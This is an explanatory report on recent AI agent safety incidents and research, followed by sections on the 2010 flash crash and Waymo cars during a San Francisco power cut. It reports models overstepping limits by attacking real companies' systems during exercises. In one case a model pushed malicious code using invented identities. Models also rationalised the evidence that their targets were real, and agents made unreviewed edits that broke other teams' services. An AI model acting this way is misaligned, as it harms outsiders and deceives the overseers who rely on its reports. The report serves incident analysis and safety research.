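In one replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. That risk is too high if attacking a real company is more than 20 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good. When the researchers then asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. They repeated this challenge many times after the model had acknowledged some chance of harm. It switched to claiming that everything was certainly simulated in 56% of cases, and it stopped or scaled back what it was doing in only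 7%.

Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

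All these replays begin mid-run, with hours of the model's earlier work in its context. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the bad behaviour may come from the model continuing its earlier pattern. This makes the exact rates doubtful, but it affects the comparison between edited and unedited records less, because both contain the same history.

### The same outputs out of context

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the record, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

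Part of the gap does not count against the original model. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, and the copies did not have that information. A careful person who trusted that statement would also read an ambiguous output as simulated. The two figures also measure different things, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model was only commenting as it worked.

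The change over time is harder to excuse. Researchers paused the record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers were yes. By the time it published, almost none were. The model had encountered more evidence of the real internet by then, so a fair reading should have made yes answers more common. It had also done many more hours of work that would have been pointless, or worse, if the internet was real.

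The internal research model did better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real. A separate copy that judged the same evidence out of context labelled 66% as real. In follow-up questions, the model always admitted at least some bias.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7, by contrast, said the company was real 89% of the time when Anthropic asked it at various points in the run. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system, apparently because the system was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not.

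Changing the record confirmed that permission was what mattered:

| Clue added to the record | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access is not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

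These results are more favourable to Opus 4.7 than the original incident was. The model respected boundaries when it saw them but did not look for them, and it mentioned ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs. Asking itself who had given it permission would have been enough to stop it. The agent at PocketOS had likewise used the token it found without asking for permission.

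Two of the other incidents suggest that some models would have stopped if given a way to. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise once its target was unreachable, but the command to do so was broken, and it tried seven more times. When researchers gave the internal research model a working command and promised not to penalise it, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. This is evidence for the July explanation, at least for these two models, because the set-up had left them with an impossible task and no way to quit.

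But one piece of good news from July now looks weaker. Anthropic had pointed out that the research model, its newest, stopped by itself when it realised it was attacking a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it the same independent chance to stop, it would have needed more than 120 further actions to have an even chance of stopping.

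### What a stated belief is worth

Much of what Anthropic's researchers read was written during the incidents, which makes it better evidence than the PocketOS agent's later confession, but it is still not a direct record of what a model believed. Anthropic found that the answers depended on how it phrased its questions. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive.

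Doubting that Claude believed it was in a simulation is not enough to conclude that it knew it was not. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The case for recklessness depends on what the model did when its evidence changed, so it can be made without settling what the model believed. An agent that acts the same way whether it calls the target real or simulated is not guided much by that belief.

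### Replicating the behaviour

Four incidents give little evidence of how often models behave like this, so Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

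Anthropic cautions that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an AI auditor ran each simulation and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. It adds that nobody knows how often real users set tasks that are both impossible and vague about authority. A further reason for caution is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said, correctly, that the environment was fake in some way. In about a quarter of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model thought the infrastructure was real but the people it met were bots or actors.

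That last point makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that correctly recognizes a simulation and then attacks it has hurt nobody and may have reasoned well. But Mythos 5 gave the same justification on the real internet. As with Haiku and the police form, uncertainty was reason enough to hold back, so even the newer models' rates are worrying.

The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises, in tasks that don't call for an attack. In a separate set of simulated software and data-engineering tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

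### The UK case, where the internet was meant to be on

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

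In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and UK AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task.

The set-up was partly to blame here too. In some runs, faulty instructions ruled out the network the model needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. But UK AISI also saw out-of-scope behaviour in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI had relied on intent-based safety, which failed. It had not specifically told the agents to avoid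 manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI later ran their own version of Anthropic's editing experiment. They edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its earlier work, adding up to 16 details to show that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four of these edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every re-run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 re-runs.

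This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement was enough to stop Mythos 5 from taking its original route, but the two experiments used different incidents, and the position of the information may also matter. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, whereas the UK edits were in a long summary of past work, and reminders to Mythos 5 seem to have less effect as soon as it returns to the task.

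Of the other six models in the comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends somewhat on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear mismatch in just three models, all of them Claude.

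Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. A common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers now keep such files because they use AI assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, whereas ordinary confusion should produce errors in both directions. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers conclude that the model was probably reasoning towards whatever would let it complete the task, though they had no access to details of its training and call their evidence about the cause indirect.

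A wider set of 100 simulated scenarios tested how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, so the problem is not specific to one company. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra was worse in this respect than earlier OpenAI models. However, Astra usually wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its rate may not carry over to the real internet.

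The rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, far below the 31% and 33% in Anthropic's replication, which also counted less advanced steps such as faking an identity. Because the rates depend on what each test counted, neither pair is a general measure of how reckless these models are.

Anthropic and UK AISI agree that the newer Claude models did better, but not on why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly credits improved alignment training, whereas UK AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test of their alignment. The newer models considered that they might be in such a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the UK scenarios.

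Both organisations also have a stake in the explanation, since one built the model and the other ran the test that went wrong. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Järviniemi and colleagues say UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

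### A defect of intent, or just the assigned goal?

In September, as in July, Anthropic found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task", but it no longer inferred from this that the incidents were mainly an operational problem. Unlike "well-intentioned", "no misaligned goal" has therefore been a stable description so far.

One response is that recklessness is a flaw in the agent's intent. Christiano defines an aligned agent as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Anthropic did not want an attack on a real company, and Mythos 5 had written that such an attack would not be okay. A human assistant who suspected that a plan would hurt strangers, then found excuses to carry on, would get little credit for loyalty to the assignment. If this is right, better alignment is the solution, and there is some evidence that it works.

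Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that it could not legitimately complete, and it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second skipped this training and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained Mythos 5 a broader set of such tasks. The median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from 6 to 2, while the released model scored 4. The test used only 12 scenarios, and Anthropic has not found a definite root cause, but the result is fairly direct evidence that training can reduce the problem.

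The opposing response is that calling this a defect of intent does not help anyone find it. The goal was the one Anthropic had assigned. Anthropic's four incidents involved no secret aims, coordination with other agents or attempts to evade oversight, so an auditor searching for these would have found nothing. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution, and Anthropic has since added one.

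The first view explains what went wrong more convincingly, because an agent's intentions include how much risk to impose on strangers and how honestly to weigh the evidence about that risk. But the second view offers better advice for testers. They need to give agents tasks that cannot be finished properly and see whether they stop, because a list of an agent's goals would not show whether it would.

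Under either view, even well-aligned models need containment. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI writes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It paused its riskiest tests after the incident. It resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

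Anthropic now also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that has been told it has no access and then finds a working connection may conclude that the connection is fake, whereas an instruction not to use the internet stays clear whether or not a connection exists. The change is easy to make, but Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder after three turns, so testers still need to disconnect the test environment from the internet.

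## Agents that do each other favours in a shared codebase

In the incidents so far, agents harmed outsiders while pursuing their own tasks. An agent can also do harm by helping another agent with its task. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies language-model agents that share a codebase. When the usual reviewer was unavailable, agents often changed files for one another, although nobody had asked them to be helpful and they gained nothing by it. Some of these changes broke software belonging to teams that had no agent present to object.

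### Alice, Bob and Dave

In the paper's example, an agent called Alice needs a change to settings.py, a file that belongs to another agent, Bob. The system prevents Alice from editing the file. Alice should send the change to a reviewer, who makes it if it is safe. But the reviewer is unavailable, and Bob, who can still edit the file, makes the change so that Alice can finish. The change breaks Dave's service, which depends on the same file.

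Alice's task required the change, and Bob, who made it, had permission to edit the file. As in a system accident, the damage came from ordinary behaviour combined with one missing safeguard. Only the reviewer had been responsible for protecting teams like Dave's.

### Favours and harm

Choudhury and colleagues distinguish between owning a file and needing to change it. Bob may own ten files but need to change only two of them for the current task, and those two are Bob's task scope. The paper writes Tᵢ for the scope of agent i, and Wₛ(A) for the set of files that an edit A changes when the codebase is in state s. An edit by agent j is out of scope if it changes anything outside Tⱼ. An out-of-scope edit that no reviewer has approved is a favour to agent i if

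Wₛ(A) ∩ (Tᵢ \ Tⱼ) ≠ ∅

In words, the edit changes at least one file that i's task requires and j's task does not. Bob's edit qualifies because settings.py is in Alice's scope but not in Bob's. It would still qualify if Bob met Alice's need with a different change than Alice had proposed.

To define harm, the paper gives each party k a score Rₖ, which depends on the files that k uses. An edit that takes the codebase from state s to state s′ harms k if

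Rₖ(s′) < Rₖ(s)

A favour is harmful if it lowers the score of anyone other than the agent it was meant to help. Bob's favour is harmful because it lowers Dave's score.

Whether a favour can be safe depends on the situation. Suppose Alice's service needs to read 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits every service to 100.

- The opportunity is *benign* if every possible favour is safe, for instance because no other service uses the limit.
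- It is *avoidable* if both safe and harmful favours are possible. Dave's service may need the limit to stay at 100, but Bob can add a separate limit for Alice.
- It is *conflicting* if every possible favour is harmful, as it would be if the software allowed only one limit.

Choudhury and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, harm requires an out-of-scope edit by a file's owner. They assume that edits approved by the reviewer never harm anyone, and that owners never cause harm by editing files within their own task scope. Agents cannot edit files they do not own, so every edit is either reviewed, in scope or out of scope. The assumptions make the first two kinds harmless, so only out-of-scope edits can cause harm. A harmful edit must also change a file that the harmed party depends on, because nothing else affects that party's score.

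This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it is only as useful as they are realistic. The assumption about in-scope edits excludes cases like the office agent that deleted the payroll templates, arguably within the scope of the job the manager had set.

### The FavorBench experiments

Choudhury and colleagues built FavorBench to measure how often agents do favours. It has ten small artificial codebases for businesses such as payments and shipping. Each codebase has five services, two owned by the active agents and three by absent teams. Two copies of the same model play the agents, and each earns points only when its own work passes hidden tests. One agent always needs changes to files that the other owns. The owner never needs anything in return, so it has no reason to trade favours. Both agents and the reviewer, a simple program, can read every message in a shared channel.

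Each run has twelve tasks. The reviewer is available only for the first two, which are warm-ups. Five of the other ten are traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service but a more careful change does not. In one trap, the requester needs a new payment status. Inserting it in the middle of a numbered list shifts the codes that other services use, whereas adding it at the end is safe. The remaining five tasks have no such dependency, so the obvious change is harmless.

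The tests agents can run still pass after a harmful change, so the agents get no direct warning. To detect harm, the researchers ran the absent teams' tests and checked whether undoing the favour fixed any failures.

Choudhury and colleagues also ran a version with real open-source code, adapting some tasks from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) so that one agent depended on a file owned by the other. *CooperBench* tests whether agents can work together on programming tasks, and found that pairs of 2025 models usually did worse than one agent doing both jobs. The adapted version has no absent team, so it can show how often agents do favours but not how often the favours cause harm.

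### How often agents helped and did harm

Agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of FavorBench runs and 95% of CooperBench runs. Counted by task, the figures were 46.9% and 69.8%. On the trap tasks, 43.7% of completed favours harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. If favours were about as common on trap tasks as on other tasks, roughly one FavorBench task in ten ended in harm.

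The models differed widely. In each cell of the table, the first figure is from runs with harmless warm-up tasks, and the second is from runs in which the warm-ups were traps and the reviewer rejected harmful changes.

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on traps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% / 67.2% | 49.7% / 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% / 41.8% | 70.3% / 52.3% |
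| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% / 34.0% | 75.2% / 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% / 29.2% | 0.0% / 1.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no harm, so agents could evidently find the safe changes with the information they had. It also did the fewest favours. In more than a third of tasks, it said it approved of the requester's proposal but did not change the file. Two warm-up tasks with a strict reviewer were enough to make the other three models' later favours noticeably safer.

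In about half of the FavorBench favours, the owner volunteered, acting on a request that the other agent had sent only to the reviewer. Owners explicitly refused in 1.4% of tasks. When they did not help, they usually did nothing or only expressed support.

However, helping seems to have been a low priority. GPT-6-Luna did favours in 86% of tasks when the owner had 15 turns to work in, 43% when it had 8, and none when it had 4. An instruction to help raised the four-turn rate to 87%, so it could have helped in that time. Models are not helpful in every setting, either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 study, tested them in a game where they lost nothing by sharing information. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible group result, while others stayed below 20%.

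### What the remedies cost

Choudhury and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-6-Luna, starting with rules about who may ask for changes and who may make them. In another variation, they replaced the shared channel with direct messages.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on traps | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
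| Make only changes that your own task needs | 0% | None occurred | 0% |
| Direct messages only | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |

The rule about asking stopped requesters from asking owners directly, but owners still saw the requests in the shared channel and often acted on them. The favours were just as likely to be harmful. Restricting the helper was far more effective, but it left requesters unable to complete any of their tasks.

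That drawback depends on the reviewer being away. In a smaller experiment where the reviewer was always available, agents did no favours and requesters succeeded in 93% of tasks. FavorBench also counts a blocked task as a failure, whereas a real team could often wait for the reviewer to come back. For most companies, some delay is probably better than a broken service.

The other remedies left agents free to help but made them aware of the harm. One was a penalty, similar to but simpler than the side-effect penalties that other researchers have written as general formulas. Both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and they saw a record of past losses. The other was feedback before each new task about what had broken in the previous one, either in a basic form or with the exact change that had caused the failure. Every task in these experiments was a trap.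 The numbers of favours below are calculated from the published rates, with 200 tasks in each condition.

| Condition | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Basic feedback | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Feedback naming the exact change | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but it also made agents more reluctant to help. In one task, an owner that had made a safe change without the penalty endorsed the same proposal under the penalty but didn't carry it out, and the requester kept appealing to a reviewer who never answered. The more detailed feedback was the better remedy in this test because it prevented almost as much harm and increased useful help. However, agents get this feedback only after something has broken. FavorBench restores the codebase after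 each task, but in a real company Dave's service would already be down.

Choudhury and colleagues also describe, but do not test, a rule that would allow an out-of-scope edit only if a check had shown that the edit would harm nobody except possibly the agent it was meant to help. They prove that no permitted edit harms anyone other than that agent if the check never wrongly passes an edit and the same two assumptions as before hold. They call the design idealised because a real system may not know everyone who depends on a file.

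### How realistic the test is

FavorBench makes favours tempting. The requester can almost never finish without the owner's file, the reviewer is absent for ten tasks in a row, and half of those tasks are traps. The percentages therefore do not measure how often agents cause this kind of harm in real work. The benchmark also defines harm as a failed test in an artificial service and does not measure how serious the failure would be.

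It is also debatable whether Bob violates a rule, though Dave's service breaks either way. The standard instructions tell agents to send the reviewer any change to a file "owned by someone else". They do not forbid owners from editing their own files for a colleague, and in many software teams the owner decides on such changes. GPT-6-Luna stopped doing favours once the instructions prohibited them, so underspecification explains at least part of its behaviour. The CooperBench instructions were somewhat clearer, since they let owners merge "their OWN changes", but favours were even more common there.

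Agents' code changes often go in without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examines projects that accept some changes without review. In these projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes went in unreviewed, compared with 8–14% of human changes, depending on the type of change. The share of agents' changes that skipped review fell over the period studied.

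### Reviewers who miss harmful changes

Real reviewers sometimes approve harmful changes, which the reviewer in FavorBench never does. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an older finding that 54% of code reviews at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved.

AI reviewers are improving but still miss many bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to public projects, each containing a bug that developers had confirmed and fixed. The reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs. The top five comments from the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs overall and 64.2% of those that people had discovered only after accepting the change.

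Bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to catch. FavorBench traps are harder to catch because the changed line can look sensible while the damage occurs in another team's service. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

Even if every change were reviewed, a realistic reviewer would let some of the same harm through. Review would still be safer than relying on favours, because a second reader would catch many of the mistakes. The reviewer could also run the absent teams' tests before accepting a change, which would catch failures like those in FavorBench even if nobody noticed them in the code.

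### Harm without favours

Agents can also break each other's work while staying within their own tasks. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents improving the same shop software at the same time. One speeds it up by keeping a copy of each price, and changes the existing update function to discard the copy whenever it changes a price. The other adds a way to update many prices at once directly in the database, which bypasses that function. Each change works alone, but with both in place the shop still shows a price of 100 after it has dropped to 80. The untested rule above would miss this error because it checks each edit separately.

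When Xia and colleagues built conflicts of this general kind into tasks based on real code, the combined software failed in 97% of 108 runs. A short message describing the other agent's finished change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. But when the researchers gave agents pairs of tasks taken from a real project's history, only one of 834 runs produced a new failure. The real tasks may understate the problem, because developers had probably made the original changes compatible before accepting them. The failure rate in everyday work is still unknown, and the difference between the built and real tasks is a good reason not to treat FavorBench's figures as typical either.

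Agents can also cause harm when they try to be kind to outsiders. In December 2025, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* gave that goal to a group of agents with real internet access. They sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators, and changed course only after the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained. The harm was minor, but the recipients had not agreed to take part. The agents then wrote guidance on asking for consent first.

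In the simulation in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), the agents mainly harmed themselves. Four copies of a model each managed one household's electricity, with instructions to keep that household supplied. They shared an energy reserve that refilled over time, and they could not talk to one another. All three model families tested kept the reserve healthy when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drew the reserve down so far within five to seven rounds that it began to refill more slowly, which reduced their own later supply.

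Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. A rule against doing favours would have made no difference, because each agent was already looking after only its own household. The operator would have needed to cap total withdrawals or make preserving the reserve part of every agent's task.

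## The 2010 flash crash and the 2025 San Francisco power cut

In the energy simulation, four agents ran down a shared reserve even though each acted reasonably. Larger groups of machines have caused similar trouble outside simulations. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. On 20 December 2025, driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut. Neither event involved language-model agents, but in both, machines followed rules that made sense for a single trader or car, and their combined actions caused the harm.

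### An order to sell 75,000 contracts

The flash crash centred on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only electronically. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the main findings of that account and adds its own analysis of the trading records. The two accounts are not independent, because the regulators drew on an early version of the paper.

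Prices had been slipping all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself in case the shares it owned fell further. It used a program that sold without regard to price or time, with a target of 9% of the volume the whole market had traded in the previous minute.

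This rule was meant to limit how far the selling pushed the price down. A large sale moves the price more in a quiet market, so it makes sense to sell more when the market is busy. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, defended the order on these grounds, saying that it adapted to market liquidity (how easily traders can find someone to trade with). But volume measures only how many contracts change hands, not how many buyers want to keep them.

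Many of the first buyers later resold the contracts they had bought. They included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs can buy and sell within thousandths of a second. These firms often resold when few buyers were left. Every resale added to the volume, and the selling program sold faster when volume rose. Over the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

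A small model shows how the loop works. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 trades a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to n trades in total, counting the program's own sale and every resale. If S is the number of contracts the program sells in a minute and V is the total volume, then:

S this minute = 0.09 × V last minute

V this minute = 10,000 + n × S this minute

| Minute | Program sells (n = 5) | Total volume (n = 5) | Program sells (n = 15) | Total volume (n = 15) |
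|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 14,500 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 16,525 | 2,115 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 17,436 | 3,755 | 66,329 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 17,846 | 5,970 | 99,544 |

With five trades per contract, selling levels off at about 1,640 contracts a minute. With fifteen, it keeps accelerating until the order is complete, the buyers run out or somebody stops it. The change happens at about eleven trades per contract, where 0.09 × n equals 1. The program is the same in both cases, so testing it in a calm market would not reveal the problem. A program that sold a fixed 900 contracts a minute would not have this feedback loop, and a minimum price would at least have limited the damage.

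These numbers are invented, and much of the actual volume that day was unrelated to Waddell & Reed. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

### The five-second pause

By 2:45:28 p.m. the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, as it was designed to do when further falls threatened to cascade. Once trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. CME Group says the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

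This is an example of a circuit breaker, a mechanism that halts a process automatically when it moves outside set limits. Using it did not require knowing the cause of the fall or anyone's motives. But it covered only the E-mini market, and the selling pressure had already spread to the stock market because some traders had been buying cheap E-minis while selling the matching shares, which normally helps keep prices in line. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, after the E-mini had started to recover, and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

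Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from ordinary investors. Some had left standing instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price. That is a sensible precaution for one person, but those instructions added to the selling.

The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is good but not conclusive. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of trades in a large share fund arrived later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data service began to label the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. They describe this finding as preliminary. Traders may have returned because of the pause, because they could trust the data again, or both.

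### Was one order to blame?

CME Group objected to how much attention regulators gave the Waddell & Reed order. The order made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. More than half of it went through while the market was rising. CME Group had its own reputation to protect, but these are serious points.

The first two points are weaker than they look. The number of willing buyers matters more than the day's total volume, and the 35,000 contracts sold before the pause were a lot for a market where offers to buy fell to about 1,000 contracts. A program that aims for 9% of the previous minute's volume will also sell less than 9% of the current minute's volume whenever volume is rising, as it does in the model. The third point is stronger. The same program sold about 40,000 contracts during the recovery without causing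 another crash, so the order cannot have caused the first one without a market already short of buyers.

Other critics disputed the details. The data firm Nanex said that Waddell & Reed's trades did not occur near the point where the crash began, according to Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*. In *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*, Flood questioned whether the program ignored price. Varma (2010) complained in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that five months of work had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

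Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms often buy the last few contracts available at a given price, or sell to the last few buyers, just before the price moves. This speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds in calm conditions, but during heavy selling it removes the remaining buyers faster. A later version of the paper found that the fastest traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell.

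A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, suggests that trading between markets broke down, so a large seller could reach only the buyers in one market. On this view, the links between markets protected the E-mini while they worked, and the crash deepened when the links failed. This is compatible with the regulators' account if the links first spread the selling and then failed, but it suggests that separating systems is not always safer.

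The regulators' explanation has the best support. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market, including those that never led to a trade, and found the explanation consistent with the data. But nobody can test whether the crash would have happened without the Waddell & Reed order, and other firms' trading programs remain secret. About 250 firms traded E-minis in the hour around the crash, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares such markets to a nuclear power plant because both are complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

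### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market for years, mainly by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. CFTC (2015) describes a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at once, a few steps above the lowest price on offer. Other traders could see the orders and might conclude that prices were about to fall. As the price moved, the program moved the orders so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. The CFTC alleged that Sarao ran the program for more than two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million of orders, and that this contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

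Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a proposed settlement, he admitted to successfully manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016). A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, after his "extraordinary cooperation" with the government (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

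Sarao's admission establishes that he acted dishonestly in the market that day, but not that his dishonesty caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the plea, considered it highly unlikely that his orders were the cause. They found little or no relationship between large orders placed as far from the current price as his were and later price movements. They could not rule out that another firm's program had reacted to his orders, but argued that even then neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result.

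Sarao aimed to profit from small, temporary price changes, and nothing in the charges suggests that he wanted a crash. If his orders did help to cause it, the crash was still a side effect, though of a bad aim. Catching spoofers is worthwhile, but a market in which one trader's fake orders could set off a crash would be fragile, and an honest trader's large order might set one off too.

### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

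The San Francisco power cut affected 130,000 customers at its worst, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and people filmed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these requests out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

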